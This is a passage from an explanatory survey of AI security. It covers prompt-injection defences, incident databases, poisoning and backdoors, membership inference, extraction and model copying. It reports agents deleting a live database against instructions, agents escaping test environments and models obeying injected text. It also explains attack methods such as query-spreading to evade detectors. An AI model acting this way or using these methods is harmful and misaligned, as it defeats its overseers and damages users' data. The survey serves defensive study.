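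The loss of usefulness from training a model to resist injections is hard to isolate. In *Climbing the Hill*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 78% of one set of tasks and 74% of another while under attack, but measuring the loss would require comparing it with the same model before the training. Meta SecAlign, also trained to resist injections, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on *AgentDyn* (2026), where the agent has to adapt its plan as it works. A defended model can therefore look more useful on a simple test than it would be in practice.

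Developers can also add a warning to the prompt, which requires no training. Nguyen's group tried this on tasks where attacks had been especially successful. Explicit instructions to ignore injections cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. Separate programs that screened the text for attacks helped less, leaving an attack success rate of about 44%.

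### Limiting what the text can cause

Another approach is to restrict what injections can do once they get past the model, on the assumption that some will. CaMeL does this by dividing the work between two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how the first makes a plan from the user's request, while the second reads outside material but has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that the plan is a computer program whose steps the second model cannot change.

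For the workshop, the program might open the notes, ask the second model for the time and room, and put the answers into an announcement. An instruction in the notes to email a stranger has no effect, because the program contains no such step. If the user did ask for an email, an attacker might try to change the recipient's address. CaMeL therefore also records where each piece of data came from and checks it against a security policy before using a tool.

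The announcement can still be wrong under this design. If the added sentence makes the second model report a starting time of 11 a.m., the program will publish the wrong time without breaking any rule. The design limits which actions an injection can cause, so it protects much better against theft or deletion than against a false fact in a document the user asked the agent to trust.

CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its task performance comparable to that of an unprotected agent, while *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes a comparatively modest loss. Both judgements rest on AgentDojo, which may understate the loss. In *AgentDyn*, undefended GPT-4o completed about half of the tasks under attack, both on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn's more changeable tasks. Most defences kept task success above 50% on AgentDojo, but every defence built on GPT-4o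 reduced it sharply on the AgentDyn tasks. Attacks on these defences rarely succeeded, largely because the defences blocked too much. A planner that never sees outside text would also struggle with a request such as "follow the setup guide", because it cannot know the steps in advance.

Simpler limits can protect an agent without a separate planner. Natanzi and Tang recommend giving an agent only the permissions it needs and restricting which sources it can use. Microsoft recommends checking who published a plugin, keeping to a fixed version so that its description cannot change unnoticed, and making agents prove their identity to one another. An assistant that can write drafts but not send them is less convenient, but it cannot email the members, whether the instruction came from an attacker or from the organiser's note to a colleague.

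## Telling an attack from an accident in real incidents

After a failure, investigators can usually find out what a system did, but it is harder to find out why, because the logs and training data belong to the company concerned and an attacker has reason to hide. Most public collections of AI incidents rely on news reports, which often leave the cause unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable.

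### How many incidents are attacks

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, is one of the best-known collections of public reports of harm involving AI. When it held 92 incidents, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) found malicious intent in eight of them. At most five of the eight were attempts to make an AI system misbehave. In three, social media users or creators manipulated a system into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Another involved fake biometrics, and the fifth was a theft of cryptocurrency that may not have involved deceiving a model.

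A later automatic classification of the database labels 416 incidents (42%) intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 other. Most of the intentional incidents are probably not attacks on models. A scammer who clones somebody's voice, for example, intends harm but uses software that is working as designed. The classification also puts 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse, including 193 cases of fraud, scams or manipulation. If all 283 are among the 416 labeled intentional, 133 other intentional incidents remain, or about 13% of the total.

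The share of reported incidents classed as intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to MIT, whose researchers devised the categories. The share involving fraud and scams also rose, and systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Deepfakes therefore probably explain much of the rise in the intentional share.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) separated real harm involving AI agents from demonstrations. They collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and kept 199 in which they could verify that an agent's own action caused the harm or served an attacker. Of the 72 incidents that did harm in ordinary use, 62 involved no attacker. Typically, the agent did what its task required but missed a hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. By contrast, 88 of the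 89 cases that researchers had demonstrated on real products involved an attacker.

The share of incidents without an attacker, 62 of 72 or 86%, depends on how the incidents are grouped. Wang and colleagues put ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group, and including them lowers the share to 76%. The labels are also uncertain. A second language model, which was not shown the first labels, classified six of the 72 cases differently on whether an attacker was present. That is a large number relative to the ten attacks among the 72.

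MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 case studies and began to grade each technique by whether it had been shown in research, demonstrated on a realistic system, or used by a real attacker. The grades are useful because the case studies include both crimes and exercises, and the exercises don't show how often criminals attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics carried out some of the attacks without malice.

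### Why unnoticed attacks are missing

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

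Losses at these steps multiply. Suppose a group of companies suffers 100 attacks and 100 accidents. People notice every accident but only half of the attacks, and they mistake half of the attacks they notice for accidents. The records will contain 25 attacks and 125 accidents, so attacks will seem to make up 17% of failures instead of 50%. People may never notice a backdoor that nobody has triggered, or a small false detail that an injection added to a document.

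Other biases inflate the recorded number of attacks. Researchers look for attacks and publish the ones that work, while an agent that deletes the wrong file seldom makes the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the media favour surprising or controversial cases and that the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on reports in English. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that developers, who have the best data, have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

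The two largest general collections also select cases differently. People submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. By mid-2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, mostly after happening to read an article about an incident. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software instead. It draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and uses language models to identify incidents and hazards that could lead to them. It may count an event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

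Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, report that the OECD monitor had more than 16,600 entries in July 2026. By early December the OECD put the total at about 19,500. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such a rise could come from more reporting, more use of AI or more harm per use. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. A count of attacks could rise for the same reasons, so neither collection can show whether attacks are becoming more common relative to accidents.

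### What real attackers do

Few studies have examined attacks on working systems. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues worked with a security company that used machine learning to detect phishing pages imitating well-known brands. They identified more than 9,000 phishing sites that had got past the detector, and two researchers studied 100 of the pages to infer how.

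The tricks were simple. Twenty-five pages showed the company's name in a different style, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left out the name. Some pages combined several tricks. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the pages used an attack from the research literature.

This is good evidence that phishers can succeed without gradients, but weaker evidence of what they intended. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) points out that only the attackers could confirm why they made a page as they did. A criminal may blur a logo to fool the detector, or may just have a poor copy of it. In the second case, the phishing is deliberate but the detector's failure is accidental. The method could also miss subtle attacks, since a reviewer is much more likely to notice a stretched logo than a pattern of tiny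 pixel changes.

The finding has not been overturned for conventional classifiers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to evade detection, but it does not report a new search for such evidence. The biggest change is in what attackers target. They can give a language model instructions in plain English, so the rarity of gradient attacks is now weak evidence that attacks in general are rare.

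Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four of the ATLAS cases, and only one involved real criminals. In 2018 two fraudsters in China used a deepfake app to turn photographs into moving faces. They used a modified phone to bypass the camera and feed the images to a face recognition system, which apparently let them keep trying without penalty. They then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company.

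Repeated attempts to fool a model can leave evidence of an attack. Eykholt and colleagues ran a black-box attack on 100 images against a classifier trained to resist attacks, and it succeeded every time, after an average of 72 queries. When they added a detector that compared each query with the previous 50, the attacker succeeded before being caught in only 13 of the 100 trials. Inserting 35 rounds of harmless queries between attempts raised that number to 23. An attacker with many accounts could spread the queries further, and one who prepares the input on a substitute model may leave no evidence at all.

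Identifying an attack also depends on someone thinking to look for one, and an engineer who has never heard of poisoning will probably record its effects as a bug. Siva Kumar and other researchers found in 2020 that only five of 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. In a 2022 survey, the figure among practitioners was 28.7%. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security, but the link with machine learning experience narrowly missed statistical significance. The sample is too small for firm conclusions.

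### Tay and Grok

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was posting offensive messages. The public record shows that users sent Tay hostile messages and that Tay posted offensive replies. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

The posts alone cannot show how the messages affected the model. Kakkad and colleagues say that the bot retrained itself on harmful tweets, which fits Siva Kumar and colleagues' description of the case as poisoning. But a chatbot can also repeat an insult from the current conversation without any change to its parameters. Only Microsoft's records could show which offensive posts came from retraining.

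People who classify AI incidents have also disagreed about the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* mentions that one classification scheme attributed a 2016 chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias". The chatbot was almost certainly Tay. That label describes the skewed data but omits the users who skewed it. The incident can be both an attack and a design failure, because the users exploited a system that learned from strangers without adequate checks.

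xAI's chatbot Grok failed publicly twice in 2025. In May it brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation. In July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI said its own update to software around the model had made the bot echo extremist posts by users.

In both cases anyone could see the posts, but the explanations came from xAI. Even if they are accurate, they do not settle whether the May failure was deliberate. It was deliberate if the person who changed the prompt wanted Grok to push the subject into unrelated conversations, but not if that person wanted a particular answer to one question and worded the instruction badly. According to xAI, the July failure was unintentional, although users trying to provoke Grok could have deliberately caused some of the replies.

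In 2026 developers also disclosed that agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems with no outside attacker directing them.

### Rebuilding an incident

Investigators can test a company's explanation without access to its logs. Wang and colleagues compared each of their 253 reports with the most detailed source available. They confirmed 168 as recorded, corrected 76, found that two conflicted with the source and could not confirm seven. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

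They then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. For each, they made one version with the reported hazard and, in nearly every case, a control without it, and ran current models in both. The effect of the hazard is

P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after being told to change nothing. The report attributed the deletion to development work sharing a database with the live site. In the replication, running the software's tests wiped the live records, and models destroyed them in about half of the runs. They did so in none of the 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database.

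Across all the replications, five models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of runs without it. The method also works for alleged attacks, where the control version replaces the injected instruction with neutral text of the same length. If the agent does the same damage in both versions, the damage did not require an attacker.

A successful replication shows that the reported cause can produce the harm, but not that it did so in the original incident. It also doesn't show who wrote an instruction or why. A failed replication is even weaker evidence of what happened. Current models did not repeat the harm in 51 of the 108 replications, but in 23 of those 51, older or weaker models did repeat it with the same set-up. The original reports may well have been right about models that have since improved.

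### Tracing an output to its training data

Investigators who have the training data can look for the examples that made a bad output more likely. The calculation follows from gradient descent. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g(b) the gradient of the loss on the bad output b. One update on z lowers the loss on b by roughly

η g(z)·g(b)

where η is the step size and the dot means multiplying the matching slopes and adding the results. If the slopes are (2, 1) for the example and (3, −1) for the output, the sum is 6 − 1 = 5. With a step size of 0.01, the update lowers the loss on the bad output by about 0.05, which makes that output more likely. Adding up these effects over every step that used the example gives it a score, and investigators start with the highest scores.

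Influence functions, another method, estimate how the output would change if the developer retrained the model without the example. They use the curvature of the loss to account for how the remaining data would limit the change in the parameters.

Both methods are approximate for large networks. A model with a billion parameters has a gradient of a billion numbers for every example, so practical versions compress the gradients and use only a few saved copies of the model. Both can also underrate near-copies, because if 50 documents teach the same behaviour, removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

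Even an accurate ranking can leave investigators with too many documents to check. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 100 million, and the method ranks them all in the top 0.1%. Investigators would still have 100,000 documents to check, 99.75% of them harmless. They can confirm a suspicion by retraining without the suspect documents, which is feasible for a small fine-tuning dataset but rarely for pretraining. They also need an example of the bad output, which for a backdoor usually means knowing the trigger.

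The score measures only an example's effect on the model, so a sincere bigot and a prankster who sent Tay the same words would get the same score. Records of where the documents came from are better evidence of intent, for instance if most of the high-scoring ones came from accounts opened in the same week. Tracing would not help with Grok if xAI's explanations are right, because in both, the cause lies outside the model's training.

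### Whether the duty to report depends on intent

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require a few developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the reportable events as catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. By that summary, the duty to report depends mainly on what happened, not on whether anyone intended it. A security breach normally implies an intruder, but a catastrophe could start with an attack or an accident, and loss of control can occur without an attacker.

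Most incidents in public databases would fall below these thresholds, and offensive posts like Tay's and Grok's almost certainly would. Neither law requires public disclosure, so the reports developers file may not improve the databases.

The EU AI Act also requires some providers to report serious incidents. Bieringer and colleagues note that its code of practice for general-purpose models includes the root cause among the details to report, so an investigator can record an attack there. Their own reporting scheme has become the basis for a standard at ETSI, a European standards body. It defines an AI security incident as an event that affects a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability and leads to certain kinds of harm. The definition does not mention an attacker, although they consider an attacker to be what distinguishes security incidents from ethical ones. An agent's accidental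 deletion of its own customer list could therefore qualify, so a count of security incidents under such a standard could include accidents as well as attacks.

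## Which attacks belong to which stage

An incident report usually gives the date of the harm, but the cause may have entered the system years earlier, through another company's dataset. The entry stage is when in the lifecycle an attacker interferes, and the effect stage is when the harm appears. The table gives both for each class of attack, along with its accidental twin, an unintentional failure that does similar damage. The access column gives the least access an attacker usually needs. The last three rows cover attacks that extract information.

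| Attack | Entry stage | Effect stage | Access needed | Property violated | Accidental twin | Who can defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning without a trigger | Data collection, fine-tuning or updating | Inference | Training data, sometimes labels | Integrity or availability | Clustered labelling mistakes | Dataset publisher, developer |
| Backdoor from poisoned data | Data collection or fine-tuning | Inference, when the trigger appears | Training data, often the input too | Integrity | A shortcut learned by chance, such as linking cows with grass | Dataset publisher, developer |
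| Tampered weights or adapter | Training by a supplier, or distribution | Inference | Parameters or training code | Integrity | Damage from compression or conversion | Supplier, customer |
| Malicious code in a model file | Distribution | Deployment, when software loads the file | The file | Any | A bug in the loading software | Customer |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | Inference | Parameters or a fine-tuning service | Limits on misuse | Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals | Fine-tuning provider, but nobody once the weights are public |
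| Evasion | Inference | Inference | Test inputs | Integrity | Fog, blur or an odd angle | Developer, operator |
| Costly inputs | Inference | Inference | Queries | Availability | Honest text that splits into many tokens | Operator |
| Jailbreak | Inference | Inference | Queries | Limits on misuse | An honest question whose odd wording gets a forbidden answer | Developer, operator |
| Indirect prompt injection | Inference | Inference, in the same session or a later one | Material the agent reads | Any | An agent that obeys a note meant for someone else | Company that builds the agent |
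| Membership inference | Inference | Inference | Queries | Confidentiality | A reply that happens to show whose data the developer used | Developer, operator |
| Reconstruction of training data | Inference | Inference | Queries | Confidentiality | Unprompted repetition of memorised text | Developer, operator |
| Copying a model | Inference | Later, when someone uses the copy | Queries | Confidentiality | A developer who unknowingly trains on another model's answers | Operator |

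### Why one stage is not enough

Suppose an attacker uploads photographs of stop signs with white squares in January. A developer collects them in March and trains a classifier in June, and a car using it misreads a sign the following winter. Nothing has failed when the developer collects the photographs, so the developer sees no symptom. By the time of the failure, the photographs may have disappeared from the web, but the behaviour can persist in the model without them (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026).

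If the carmaker records this only as an inference failure, its engineers may look for the fault in the camera software. Recording it only as a training failure may lead them to overlook measures they can still take on the road, such as checking signs against a map. Vassilev and colleagues say that availability attacks can start during training, even though people usually feel the effects in deployment. The same is true of most poisoning.

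An attack can also do harm before a model runs. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a toolkit for building models. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's pre-release version on Linux could get the malicious package instead of the real one, and it exposed sensitive information from their machines.

The stages also form a loop, because inputs to one version of a model often become training data for the next. In 2020 researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software used for extortion. Many samples had reached VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, within a short time. The samples shared 74% to 98% of their code and had the same creation time. Somebody had used a tool to generate variants of one file, and detectors still assigned them to the same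 family, although some would not run. These files were inputs to the current detector and also training data for its successor, and Vassilev and colleagues count this as poisoning that relied on continual updating.

### How five schemes place the same attacks

Vassilev and colleagues use two stages, training and deployment, and treat inference as part of deployment. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for scoring the risks to a particular system, also uses two stages, training and serving. Natanzi and Tang use eight stages. They separate "prompting and inference" from "deployment and maintenance", and they add stages for stored documents and memory, and for an agent's use of tools.

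MITRE sorts attacks by the attacker's aim at each step. The 16 aims include reconnaissance, persistence (keeping a foothold) and exfiltration (getting data out). MITRE separately labels defences with six lifecycle phases, none of which is inference. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by direction instead of stage. An attack goes from data to model if bad data changes the model's behaviour, and from model to data if the model's answers reveal its training data.

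The fifth scheme is a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models, published by the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection still ranks first, ahead of sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The next three cover supply chains, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption, which includes running up computing costs. The last four are misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in the search of stored documents, and unsafe handling of the model's output.

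| Attack | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE | OWASP | Natanzi and Tang | Wang and Luan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Training | Preparing an attack, and persistence | Data and model poisoning | Several stages, starting with data collection | Data to model |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Misuse, through control of the model | Poisoning a model, or obtaining a tool | Data and model poisoning | Post-training | Data to model |
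| Costly inputs | Deployment | Denial of service, or running up costs | Unbounded consumption | Deployment and maintenance | Not listed |
| Extraction of training data | Deployment | Exfiltration through queries | Sensitive information disclosure | Pretraining | Model to data |

The disagreement over deployment and inference matters in practice because a company decides at deployment which tools an agent can use and which accounts it can open, while an attacker's email arrives later, at inference. Merging deployment and inference obscures the fact that the company's best chance to limit an injection comes before the email arrives. The two-stage division is still useful for separating attacks that change the model's weights from attacks that don't.

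Natanzi and Tang list training-data extraction under pretraining, when the model memorises text, while Vassilev and colleagues list it under deployment, when the attacker sends queries. The two placements are compatible because the weakness arises during pretraining but the attacker exploits it at inference.

The OWASP and NIST categories are harder to reconcile for harmful fine-tuning. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the new OWASP list merges it into data and model poisoning, whereas Vassilev and colleagues treat the removal of refusals as a kind of misuse in NIST's taxonomy. A count of poisoning cases based on OWASP's category could therefore include people who remove the refusals from their own copy of a model, while a count based on NIST's would exclude them.

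OWASP's categories also mix methods with results. Prompt injection is a method, while misinformation is a result that can occur without an attacker, so the false starting time in the workshop announcement could fit either category. Prompt injection can also happen without an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes it as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. As the headline suggests, the ranking does not measure frequency. Invicti reports that the vote behind the list and the incident data fully agreed on only one entry, sensitive information disclosure.

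OWASP maps its list to the NIST and MITRE schemes, which helps a company translate its records. But if the company recorded a case only as "poisoning", no mapping can show whether somebody corrupted the company's data or removed a model's refusals.

Wang and Luan give little attention to evasion because other surveys already cover it. Their scheme is better at showing how attacks affect one another. Poisoning can make membership inference easier, and an attacker who has copied a model can develop other attacks on the copy in private. One attack can also hinder another. In a study they cite, a backdoor made a later attempt to copy the model less effective.

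### Backdoors that need no control of the input

According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only published attacks that require control of both the training data and the test inputs. An attacker using the white square needs both to make a particular car misread a particular sign.

The statement, which concerns predictive models such as classifiers, is not true of every backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues themselves cite a face recognition backdoor that responded to physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings, so a stranger wearing a similar pair might set it off by accident. In language models, Hu and colleagues' triggers are ordinary text in users' own requests, so the attacker doesn't have to touch the input. An attacker doesn't always need to control the training data either, since changing the training code can also install a backdoor.

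An attacker who uses a rare trigger can choose when the backdoor acts, but has to get the trigger to the model. A common trigger can appear without the attacker's help, but it lets the attacker choose only the kind of victim, and every unplanned activation gives someone a chance to notice the backdoor. A backdoor attack requires a way to change the model and an input that contains the trigger, whether or not the attacker supplies that input. MITRE lists poisoning a model and inserting a trigger as separate techniques, so an analyst can record the first without the second.

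### Attacks that work when the model is right

Membership inference, which reveals whether a record was in the training data, can be harmful in itself. If a model was trained on patients with a rare disease, anyone in the data probably has the disease. Training lowers the model's loss on its training examples, so in the simplest method the attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if its loss is below a threshold. Suppose the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. A record with p = 0.98 has a loss of 0.02, and one with p = 0.70 has a loss of about 0.36, so a threshold of 0.1 would flag only the first.

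Some records are so easy to predict that their loss is low even if the model wasn't trained on them. An attack called LiRA accounts for this by training substitute models, some with the record and some without, and fitting a bell curve to each group's scores. Suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 2 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model's score is 3.8, it is about five times as likely under the first curve, so the record was probably in the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a more recent attack that needs only one extra model, which predicts the range of confidence to expect for each record.

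In its July 2026 ATLAS data, MITRE still graded membership inference as "feasible", its label for techniques shown in research. This grade is weak evidence that criminals do not use the technique, because the queries can look like normal use.

Reconstruction recovers the content of the training data. Against a classifier, model inversion typically produces a representative image of a class, such as a face that resembles a person, rather than an actual training photograph. Attackers can extract exact text from a language model by supplying the start of a document, letting the model continue, and using membership inference to separate memorised passages from invented ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence and repeatedly letting the model continue. Larger models are more vulnerable, and an attacker who knows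 more of the text can extract more of the rest.

Copying a model is easiest when it is linear. For example, if the owner of the earlier classifier, with weights 2, −3 and 1, sells access to its scores, an attacker can send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and read off the three weights. Copying a neural network takes many more queries, and the attacker usually settles for an imitation trained on the original's answers.

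In 2020 researchers at Berkeley copied commercial translation services this way and nearly matched their quality. They then used the copies to design inputs that made Google Translate and Systran change chosen words or leave out whole sentences. MITRE labels model copying "realized", meaning that real attackers have used it.

A newer attack recovers part of a commercial language model exactly. The last layer of such a model might turn an internal state of 4,000 numbers into scores for 100,000 tokens. The scores then vary in at most 4,000 independent directions, however many sets an attacker collects, and counting those directions reveals the size of the state. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and colleagues obtained this size from models in commercial use, along with the last layer, apart from differences that do not affect the output.

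None of these attacks requires the model to make an error. The Berkeley researchers needed good translations to make a good copy, and attackers identify training records from the model's confident, correct answers. A reconstructed article does the most damage when it matches the original word for word. A developer who monitors only accuracy would miss these attacks because they breach confidentiality.

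### Repetition without an attacker

A model can also repeat memorised text when nobody is trying to extract it. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant for a sample letter and gets one containing a real person's name and telephone number from the training data. The employee may be satisfied with the letter, but if somebody else notices the leak and uses the same prompt to collect telephone numbers, that is an attack.

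Natanzi and Tang call the accidental inclusion of personal information in training data "passive contamination", to distinguish it from active poisoning. They report that text is easiest to extract if it is rare or if the training data contains many copies of it. Removing duplicates and personal details before training therefore reduces passive contamination and makes extraction harder. To measure the remaining risk, developers can add canaries, which are invented strings that appear nowhere else, to the training data and test whether the trained model produces them.

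A developer cannot simply prevent all memorisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Feldman that a model has to memorise some training labels to reach nearly the best possible accuracy. If only one training photograph shows an unusual sign, for example, the classifier has no wider pattern to learn and has to memorise that photograph. This is a reason to keep photographs of rare signs in the training data, but it does not justify keeping telephone numbers.

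Model copying has an unintentional counterpart, though the match is less exact. People publish a model's answers on the web, another developer collects them along with other web data, and the new model ends up partly imitating the old one. Natanzi and Tang warn that errors and the effects of attacks can reinforce themselves as they pass from model to model in this way.

### What each defender can undo

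The people who collect the data can easily delete a bad source before training. After training, the developer has to remove its influence from the model, which researchers call unlearning. The exact method is to retrain from scratch or from a saved copy that predates the bad data. If the bad data came in 80% of the way through training, restarting from a copy saved just before that point avoids repeating 80% of the work. This requires the developer to have kept the copy and to know when the data came in. Approximate methods adjust the finished weights instead, which takes less computing but gives weaker guarantees.

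Developers can protect individual records during training with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise. In its simplest form, it guarantees that no result is more than e^ε times as likely with a given record in the data as without it. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. The US Census Bureau used an ε of 19.61 for its 2020 release, which gives a factor of over 300 million. The actual protection may be much stronger than this worst case, but it is hard to measure.

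Differential privacy limits membership inference and reconstruction. It protects the data rather than the model, so it does not prevent copying. A developer who trains a model without it would have to retrain the model to get the same guarantee.

A company that sells fine-tuning can delete an unsafe model from its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. Repairs after fine-tuning are also unreliable. When Li and colleagues tested defences against attacks from a different phase, most of them failed.

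The operator of a finished model usually cannot remove a backdoor, but can limit the damage by withdrawing an agent's access to email or reverting to an earlier version. Returning less detailed scores and limiting the number of queries make the model harder to copy or evade. MITRE warns that query limits may not stop attacks that need few queries or run on an offline copy.

During use, an operator can block a hostile input or delete a poisoned memory. MITRE recommends keeping known good versions of an agent's memory so the operator can restore them. Natanzi and Tang recommend logging the model version, the documents the agent retrieved and the details of each tool call. A company that starts logging these only after it discovers an injection may be unable to work out which earlier sessions were affected.

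Leaks are the hardest failures to reverse. A company can correct a false announcement or change a leaked password, but it cannot make people forget a patient's diagnosis. A rival who has copied a model keeps the copy even after the owner closes the rival's account.
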